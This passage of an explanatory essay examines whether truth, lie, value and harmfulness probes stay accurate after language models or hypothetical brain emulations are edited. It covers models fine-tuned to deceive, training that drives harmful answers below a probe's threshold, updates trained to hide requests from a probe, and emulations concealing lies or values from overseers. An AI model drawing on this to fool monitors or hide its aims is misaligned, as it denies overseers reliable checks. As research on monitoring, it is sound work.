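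The second probe continued to work on general science questions, but it reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation, as did many of the model's answers. Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 percent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 percent. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. A science-fiction story had much less effect. The chakra and consciousness conversations had little effect on a smaller version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights.

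Lampinen and colleagues think that the model is playing a role and has not changed its beliefs in any deeper sense. The probe's output could then fairly measure what is true within the role, but anyone who used it to detect false statements would get the wrong answer.

Their results also show that general questions are a weak test of a decoder after an edit. A decoder could still work when a laboratory asked the edited emulation hundreds of general questions with known answers, yet it might fail on the subject of the edit. After removing the memory of a car accident, the laboratory would need to test questions about the accident, driving and injuries, where labels would be hardest to get. Laubrock found that a change of material alone can reverse a probe. In several models, a probe trained to detect AI authorship in newspaper articles ranked short chat messages in the wrong order, with a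 d' of about −0.5.

### Probes for a model's own behavior and beliefs

Most of the successful transfers above involve a property of the text. The evidence is weaker for decoders that estimate something about the mind that produced the activity, such as its values or whether it is lying. Alpman and Altun included one example, a probe that predicts sycophancy, here meaning that a model changes its answer to agree with the user. When they moved probes between models, AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic probes and from 0.78 to 0.71 for mean-difference probes.

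These drops have two possible causes. First, the two models may be sycophantic in response to different requests, so a probe that predicts the first model's behavior will be wrong about the second's even if the map is perfect. Second, the map may lose the direction that carries the signal. Alpman and Altun attribute 31 percent of the drop for mean-difference probes to the first cause and 69 percent to the second. On a narrower set of requests, nearly all of the drop came from disagreement between the models. They needed to know how each model behaved to separate the two causes.

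In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) applied fixed truth probes to models with deliberately altered beliefs. They trained the probes on true and false statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. They then fine-tuned the models on invented documents about a fictional company and its AI assistant. This training also taught the models hidden habits, such as promoting themselves.

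As a side effect of the training, the models began to treat other fictional things as real. Qwen3-14B's estimate of the chance that Harry Potter is real rose from 1 to 55 percent, and the fixed probes' AUC for telling real things from fictional ones in that model fell from 0.84 to 0.65. But if the model now treats Harry Potter as real, a probe that measures its beliefs should give him a higher score, so the drop in AUC doesn't by itself show that the probes were out of date.

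Other results from Nutter and colleagues suggest that the probes had also lost accuracy. On the original kinds of factual statement, which were unrelated to the invented documents, their AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.90 in one of the test formats. The probes also showed different changes from the model's answers. In the answers, the probability that real people, places and companies were real stayed at about 91 percent, while the probability for made-up ones rose from 6 to 60 percent. In the probes' readings, the probability fell from 76 to 60 percent for real things and rose only from 45 to 50 percent for made-up ones. At least one of these measures must be misleading, and for the real things it is more likely to be the probes, because there was no obvious reason for the model's belief in them to fall.

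The editing method affected the probes as much as the edit's content did. Nutter and colleagues also trained the change on the base model and then added the resulting weight difference to the finished assistant. This version believed in the invented company just as strongly, but the fixed probes' AUC for telling real things from fictional ones fell only to 0.75. In a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the same probes' AUC fell by no more than 0.02 with either method. Engineers with several ways to make the same edit to an emulation could therefore use statements unrelated to the edit to compare how much each method disturbed the decoders.

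The closest tests on deception do not cleanly compare the same lies before and after an edit. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained probes on lies that a model told on instruction, then applied the probes to fine-tuned models that deceived without instruction. The probes separated deceptive from honest answers in one model but failed in another, whose written reasoning didn't match its final answer.

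*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) also covers models fine-tuned to lie, including one that can tell a user's gender but denies that it can. These lies don't exist in the original model, so there is no earlier detection rate to compare with. As a control, the study also has the original model read the same transcripts. If a detector can separate lies from honest answers only in the fine-tuned model's activations, it must be responding to that model's state and not to the words.

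Developers can also run a probe on the original model instead of the retrained one. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the original model reads the fine-tuned model's answers, and the lie detector uses the original model's activations. A detector trained on the fine-tuned model's activations gave the same results within the margin of error. With an emulation, developers could similarly show an edited copy's statements to an unedited copy and apply the old decoder to the unedited copy. The decoder would stay calibrated, but it could detect only lies that the unedited copy could recognize from the statements.

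In the same study, the detector separated lies told on instruction from honest answers almost perfectly but barely recognized lies that the model told without being asked. Only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive answers in the smaller model's test set were uninstructed lies, so the overall score mostly reflected how well the detector caught instructed ones. Asking an edited emulation to lie could therefore be a poor way to retest a lie decoder.

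## Telling an outdated decoder from a changed value in an edited emulation

Suppose an emulation likes apples and dislikes pears, and a value decoder calibrated on it outputs 3 for apples and −3 for pears. After an edit, the two outputs swap. The laboratory needs to know whether the emulation's tastes have changed or the decoder is outdated. Several proposed tests might help, but nobody has an emulation to try them on, so the evidence for them comes from animals and language models.

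### Two edits with the same output

After a value reversal, the neurons still use the same code, but the emulation now likes pears and dislikes apples. After a code reversal, the emulation still likes apples, but the neurons now signal liking with the activity that used to signal disliking, and the circuits that receive these signals have changed to match.

If v is the emulation's liking for a fruit and c is the sign of the code, which is 1 at calibration, then the activity along the readout direction is c × v. A value reversal flips the sign of v and a code reversal flips the sign of c, so both edits produce the same activity along that direction. The recorded activity could even match neuron for neuron, in which case no analysis of it could show which edit had happened. If the engineers had been working on motivation and so thought beforehand that a value reversal was three times as likely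 as a code reversal, the scores should not change that estimate.

A code reversal requires a change in the receiving circuits as well as in the recorded neurons. If an engineer flipped only the neurons' signals, the receiving circuits would respond to liking as if it were disliking, and the emulation would start choosing pears. For most purposes that would be a change of value, even if some earlier circuit still favored apples. The meaning of the neurons' activity depends on how the rest of the emulation uses it, so the laboratory has to look beyond the decoder's inputs. The table shows the result each test would give if it worked perfectly.

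| Test | After a code reversal | After a value reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Old decoder's score for apples | −3 | −3 |
| The same score after realignment | 3 (right) | 3 (wrong) |
| Free choice between the fruits | Apples | Pears |
| Pushing activity toward a higher score for apples | Fewer choices of apples | More choices of apples |
| Inserting the unedited copy's activity | Chooses pears | Chooses apples |

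### Limits on checking a decoder without labels

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied how to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data from old labelled data and new unlabelled data. They proved that, in general, this requires assumptions about how the data changed that are strong enough to determine the probability of each label for every input.

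Garg and colleagues show that the same data can fit two common assumptions about what changed, and that these can imply different error rates. Under "covariate shift", the mix of inputs changes, but a given input is as likely to have a given label as before. Under "label shift", some labels become more common, but the mix of inputs for each label stays the same.

Suppose the lie decoder keeps its usual threshold of 2.33, 10 percent of answers were lies before an edit, and the scores afterwards are distributed exactly as they would be if half the answers were lies. Under label shift, half the answers are lies, and the decoder is wrong about 32 percent of all answers. Under covariate shift, an answer with a given score is as likely to be a lie as it was before the edit, so only 26 percent of answers are lies, and the decoder is wrong about 14 percent of all answers.

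Garg and colleagues also developed a practical method for estimating a classifier's accuracy on new data. It uses labelled data to find a confidence threshold that the classifier exceeds as often as it is right. The share of new examples above that threshold is the estimated accuracy. In tests on image and text data, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. However, the method would fail on a code reversal. Suppose the emulation likes half of the options, and a decoder that sorts them into liked and disliked is right 84 percent of the time. The decoder is still right 84 percent of the time after a value reversal, but only 16 percent after a code reversal. Its confidence has the same distribution in both cases, so the method would estimate 84 percent for each.

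These results describe what can happen when the change is unrestricted, but real changes are often simpler. Shire and Kim summarize a project that proved that no label-free correction works after every update. The same project found that post-training mostly shifted all of a probe's scores by a similar amount. Re-centering the scores on unlabelled inputs corrects such a shift, but it is hard to know whether an edit caused only that kind of change.

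*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) gives a practical example, a probe that estimates whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On a new benchmark, the probe was right 14 percent of the time at its old threshold and 87 percent at a threshold chosen with labels from the benchmark. Correcting for label shift without labels would have failed because that correction starts from the share of examples above the old threshold, which no longer worked. Rescaling the probe's confidence would not have moved any example across the threshold. Even corrections that used labels helped only when label frequencies had changed, which a user may have no way to know.

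More unlabelled data doesn't help either. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that two situations can produce identical unlabelled data but require different thresholds. By their formula for how many labels are enough, a laboratory that used two kinds of label and wanted 95 percent confidence in its thresholds would need at least 42 verified lies to set a threshold that catches 90 percent of lies, and 437 for one that catches 99 percent. Halving the error in the threshold takes about four times as many labels. A laboratory could easily collect 437 answers, but it would have to know they were lies, and they would have to be typical of the lies it wanted to catch.

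### What an emulation makes easier

An emulation has no electrodes to fail, and its software can record every neuron. The engineers have a complete list of the synapses they changed. They can also save the emulation's state, run it again from the same moment with one change, and compare the results, which nobody can do with an animal.

Some problems would remain. If the synapses still learn, the neural code can drift after the edit, and the list of changes would soon be incomplete. The laboratory could switch off learning during a test, but the results might not hold once learning is back on. Most importantly, complete recordings don't include labels, because no single variable in the software records how much the emulation likes apples.

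With full access to the emulation, the laboratory has, in principle, all the information it needs to tell the two reversals apart. The limits on unlabelled data apply to the decoder's inputs, but the reversals leave different physical traces elsewhere in the emulation. A code reversal changes how the receiving circuits respond to the recorded neurons, while a value reversal changes the circuits that evaluate fruit. To use these traces, the laboratory would have to find the relevant synapses among trillions and work out what they do.

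### Comparing edited and unedited copies

The laboratory could fit a map from the edited emulation's activity to that of a saved unedited copy. This kind of realignment repaired many of the probes on retrained language models, but it can also hide a real change of value. Suppose the edit changed the activity along the readout direction from 3 to −3 for apples and from −3 to 3 for pears. The best-fitting map multiplies the activity by −1, so the realigned decoder still outputs 3 for apples. That output is correct if the edit reversed the code, but if it reversed the values, the output is wrong and the realignment has erased the change the laboratory was looking for. Realignment is valid only if both copies place the same value on the inputs used to fit the map.

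To meet this condition, the laboratory could fit the map only on things whose value the edit was unlikely to change. If the engineers meant to alter only the taste for apples, it could use pears, plums, music and old friends. If the activity for all of these matched between the copies and only the activity for apples moved, a changed taste for apples would be the simplest explanation. The animals that ate one food until it lost its appeal changed in this selective way. But an edit to general motivation might change the value of everything, leaving nothing to compare with. Arithmetic problems would be safe to use because the emulation probably doesn't care about them, but for the same reason they would barely move its activity along the readout direction, so they would reveal little about the map there.

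Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map by giving their probes the angles between a new input's activation and the activations for a fixed set of "anchor" inputs. They run the same anchors through both versions of the model. After they trained a model with 7 billion weights to refuse unsafe requests, probes using one variant of the method lost an average of only 0.001 to 0.012 in AUC. With another variant, that model's probes went out of date more often than standard probes.

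Angles probably transfer well because they stay the same when all the activity rotates or reflects together. Both reversals reflect all the activity together, so an anchored decoder would output the old preferences after either one. It could detect a new taste for pears only if the anchors had kept their old values.

If the emulation amplifies small differences, even a trivial edit could put two copies in different states within seconds, despite identical inputs. To account for this, the laboratory could restart both copies many times from the same saved moment, with different random noise each time, and compare the averages.

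### New labels from lies and choices

Asking the edited emulation whether it lied is circular, because its answers are good labels only if it is honest about its lies. Suppose it tells 100 lies and admits to 60. The laboratory labels the other 40 "honest" and retrains the decoder, which learns to give low scores to the lies that the emulation most wants to hide. If the laboratory then tests both decoders on labels that also come from the emulation's answers, the new one looks better, because every hidden lie that the old decoder caught counts as a false alarm.

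Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss the same problem in language models in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They write that questioning a model, and rephrasing the questions to check that its answers are consistent, is often enough to find out what it believes, but may not be if the model is keeping up a lie.

Lies told on instruction avoid the circularity, but they may not be attempts to deceive. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent with something to hide from the president. The model wrote stage directions for itself, such as snapping to attention, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

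An apparent lie can also be a sincere statement of a changed belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. They think the instructions had changed its belief. A memory edit would deliberately change a belief in a similar way. The unedited copy remembers the car accident, so its answers can't be used to label whether the edited copy is lying when it says there was no accident.

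The laboratory might get better labels by varying what the emulation thinks its listener knows. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. A strategic liar would adapt to what the listener believes. The laboratory could tell one copy of the emulation that the questioner has seen a video of the accident, and another that no record exists. If only the first copy admits the accident, the second is probably lying. This test assumes that neither copy suspects a trick, and that hearing about the video doesn't persuade the first copy that the accident happened.

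Choices could supply the labels for values. A free choice between apples and pears distinguishes the two reversals, provided the emulation chooses what it wants. Real consequences discourage pretending, because an emulation that hides a liking for apples has to go without them. The laboratory could raise the stakes until pretence became unlikely, but an emulation with a long-term aim might accept any loss the laboratory was willing to impose. The laboratory also couldn't safely offer the things it would most want to ask about, such as a chance to escape its control.

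With good labels, the laboratory can train a new decoder on the edited emulation and compare it with the old one, but the comparison may still be hard to interpret. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports an experiment on reinforcement learning for programming tasks in which a fixed probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss. The rest could be information that the model had lost, or information that it still held but the refitted probe couldn't read.

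### Pushing activity and following the signal

Researchers could run a causal test without asking the emulation what it wants. While the emulation considers apples, software would push its activity along the readout direction toward a higher score, then record how often it chose apples. More apple choices would mean that this activity still promotes choosing, as it did at calibration, while fewer would indicate that the code had reversed. Researchers should also try pushes of the same size in random directions, since any disturbance might affect the choice.

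Animal experiments give some support to this idea. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* cites evidence that electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, where researchers have found strong value signals, can bias choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) also conclude that the area plays a causal part, in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*.

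In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, however, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) found that inactivating the middle part of the area in rats did not change their choices between goods. Earlier work had found no effect on choices from inactivating the outer part either. The 2018 inactivation did work, since it disrupted the same rats' performance on a different task, in which each reward took more effort than the last. A value signal that a decoder can read may therefore matter for one kind of behavior and not another. If pushing that signal had no effect on an edited emulation's choices, the laboratory would need to know whether it had affected them before the edit.

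A push can also have an effect for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that changing a network's activity along a chosen direction can alter its behavior through a "dormant" pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) works through their simplest example, a network whose internal state has three numbers:

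- The first number equals the input but has no influence on the output.
- The second is always zero, but the output would rise by twice its value if it changed.
- The third equals the input, and the network adds it to the output. This is the pathway the network really uses.

When the input is 1, the state is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. A decoder that adds the first two numbers reads the input perfectly, because the first number equals the input and the second is zero. If the input is 0 and we change the state only along the decoder's direction until the decoder reads 1, the state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the output is again 1. That output came entirely from the second number, which the network never uses in normal operation, so it doesn't show that the decoder found the signal that controls the output.

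If engineers cut the pathway through the third number during an edit, the input would no longer affect the output. But the decoder would still read the input perfectly, and the push would still change the output, so a laboratory could wrongly conclude that the signal still controlled behavior.

One precaution is to compare the effect of the push with the effect of replacing all of the recorded activity with activity the network produces naturally. In a real language model that Makelov and colleagues studied, a change along one direction reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7 percent, while replacing all the activity in the same component changed it by only 8 percent. This result is suspicious because a partial change shouldn't have a much larger effect than a complete one. But *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that comparing sizes isn't enough, and in the three-number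 network the two effects are equal.

If the laboratory has copies of both emulations, it could insert the unedited one's activity for apples into the edited one. If the edit reversed the value, the receiving circuits still use the old code, so the emulation should go back to choosing apples. If the edit reversed the code, the old activity would now signal dislike to those circuits, and the emulation should choose pears. The inserted activity is natural for the original mind, so it is less likely to trigger a dormant pathway. The method requires matching the neurons of the two copies, which is a problem if the edit added or removed any. The rest of the emulation might also overwrite the inserted activity almost immediately.

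The laboratory could instead follow the signal forward through the wiring. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* takes this approach in rats, whose choices depended on both the orbitofrontal cortex and a connected part of the striatum, deeper in the brain. In an emulation, engineers could calculate how a small change in each recorded neuron would affect the next circuit. They would have to repeat this for each later circuit until they reached behavior, because a circuit in the middle may have changed its code too. The commands to the virtual body's muscles have a known meaning, so the analysis could end there. A taste for apples is probably close enough to action for this to work. An intention that the emulation won't act on for years would be much harder to trace.

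The AI alignment research group ARC considers a related problem in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* An AI model may predict reassuring sensor readings because all is well or because someone has tampered with the sensors. The readings are the same in both cases, but the mechanism inside the model that produces the prediction should differ. ARC has looked for training methods that exploit this difference. A laboratory that found two different mechanisms in an emulation would still have to decide which one was the emulation's value.

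### Editing in small stages

The engineers could divide an edit into, say, twenty stages and recalibrate the decoder after each one. If the decoder's output suddenly reversed at stage 12, they could examine the short list of synapses changed in that stage and return to a saved copy from stage 11. With reliable new labels at every stage, the decoder could remain accurate throughout.

Without labels, making the edit in stages could hide a changed value better than making it all at once. Suppose the emulation's liking for its work falls from 7 to 3 over the twenty stages, or 0.2 per stage. If the laboratory treats each 0.2 change as drift in the neural code and realigns the decoder, the decoder will still output 7 at the end, and no single change will have looked large enough to investigate. Comparing every stage with the original emulation would reveal the accumulated difference, but not whether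 the value or the neural code had changed. Random alignment errors would also build up, as they do in brain-computer interfaces.

Staging also requires that a partly finished edit leave a working mind. Engineers could strengthen a set of synapses by a twentieth at a time, but a new circuit might do nothing useful, or cause harm, until they had connected all of it. An emulation that learns between stages would also adapt to each partial edit, so it might end up different from one given the same edit all at once.

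### Choosing edits by the decoder's score

So far the decoder has only observed the edits. If engineers also use it to choose them, they will tend to pick edits that mislead it. Suppose they try 100 edits and keep the one that raises an honesty decoder's score the most. Each edit changes the score partly by changing the emulation's honesty and partly by disturbing the code. If both effects are random, independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_h and σ_c, the share of the winning edit's gain that comes from greater honesty is on average

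σ_h² / (σ_h² + σ_c²)

If real changes in the value and disturbances to the code are equally variable across edits, half of the top-scoring edit's apparent improvement is real. If the disturbances have three times the standard deviation, only a tenth is real. Trying more edits raises the top score but doesn't increase the share that is real.

Approving every edit that scores above a threshold distorts less than searching for the highest score. Suppose 20 percent of the candidate edits preserve honesty, and the decoder approves 90 percent of those and 15 percent of the rest. An approved edit then has a 60 percent chance of preserving honesty. This assumes that engineers don't adjust rejected edits until they pass. If they do, a slight change to the code may be enough to get a bad edit approved.

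*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) measured what happens when a decoder's score directly guides the changes. The researchers took two language models that complied with harmful requests and fine-tuned each to lower the score that a harmfulness probe gave its answers, with a penalty for changing its ordinary behavior too much. They kept the probe fixed in some runs and updated it after every training step in others, either continuing from its previous weights or retraining it from scratch.

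With a fixed probe, training soon reached its goal by the probe's measure, but the models kept giving harmful answers and stayed above 0.40 on a separate harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The activity for harmful and harmless answers had both shifted along the readout direction until the harmful answers fell below the threshold. A newly trained probe could still easily tell the two apart, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the value in the original models.

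Updating the probe worked much better, and harmful answers became much less common. The probe's weights rotated by up to about 90° from their starting direction as the model changed. Retraining from scratch gave similar results. In a separate honesty experiment, a model's score on a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

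However, the models did not always improve in the desired way. When the researchers asked one for a tutorial on making a bomb, it gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". The models openly refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests, and many of their other answers were garbled. Engineers who chose an emulation's edits this way might likewise get an edit that produced the desired decoder reading without making the change they intended.

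The method also depended on labels that might not be available for an emulation. The researchers updated the harmfulness probe at every step with the same 1,500 labelled answers. These were existing texts, so their labels stayed correct even as the model changed. An emulation's own lies would need new labels after each edit. Fresh honesty probes still detected instructed lies almost perfectly after training, with an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99. For lies told under pressure, the probes' AUC was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

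Selection can also defeat the checks on a decoder. Shire and Kim trained updates to hide one category of harmful request from a probe. For one of the three categories they tried, three of five attempts lowered detection without triggering the checks based on AUC or stored harmless requests. A set of labelled harmful requests covering all three categories revealed the problem.

As a precaution, engineers could keep some decoders out of the selection process and use them only to inspect the result. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that developers' ability to measure alignment depends on which measures they have not trained on. The reserved decoders would no longer provide an independent check if engineers kept rejecting edits until one passed those decoders too. They could also become outdated for the same reasons as the other decoders.

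### The ethics of test copies

Most of these tests need copies of the emulation, often many. Testing fifty copies at each of twenty stages would require a thousand. Linssen and Koene write that an emulated individual would potentially have a claim to human rights and would be a person like anyone else. They propose legal and ethical standards for an emulation's fidelity, with a minimum set of standard tests. If they are right that an emulated individual is a person, these tests would be research on people, and deleting the copies afterwards might be killing them.

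The tests could also harm the copies while they ran. A half-finished edit might leave a copy confused or in pain. Pushing its activity along a value direction might make it want or dread something for no reason it could understand. Telling it that a video of its accident exists means lying to it about a traumatic event.

The person whose brain the laboratory scanned could agree to all this in advance, but their consent probably would not bind copies who can suffer and may want to go on living. An edited copy might not share the values that led the original to agree. A copy's own consent would be better evidence of what it wants, but an edit could have changed its willingness to consent, and the experiment may be testing whether the copy is sincere.

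A laboratory could reduce the harm by running copies briefly, storing them instead of deleting them, and offering choices between pleasant things. But mild choices reveal little about what an emulation would do when the stakes were high, and short runs would miss changes that take weeks to appear. A copy that expected deletion if it failed would have a strong reason to hide whatever the laboratory was looking for.
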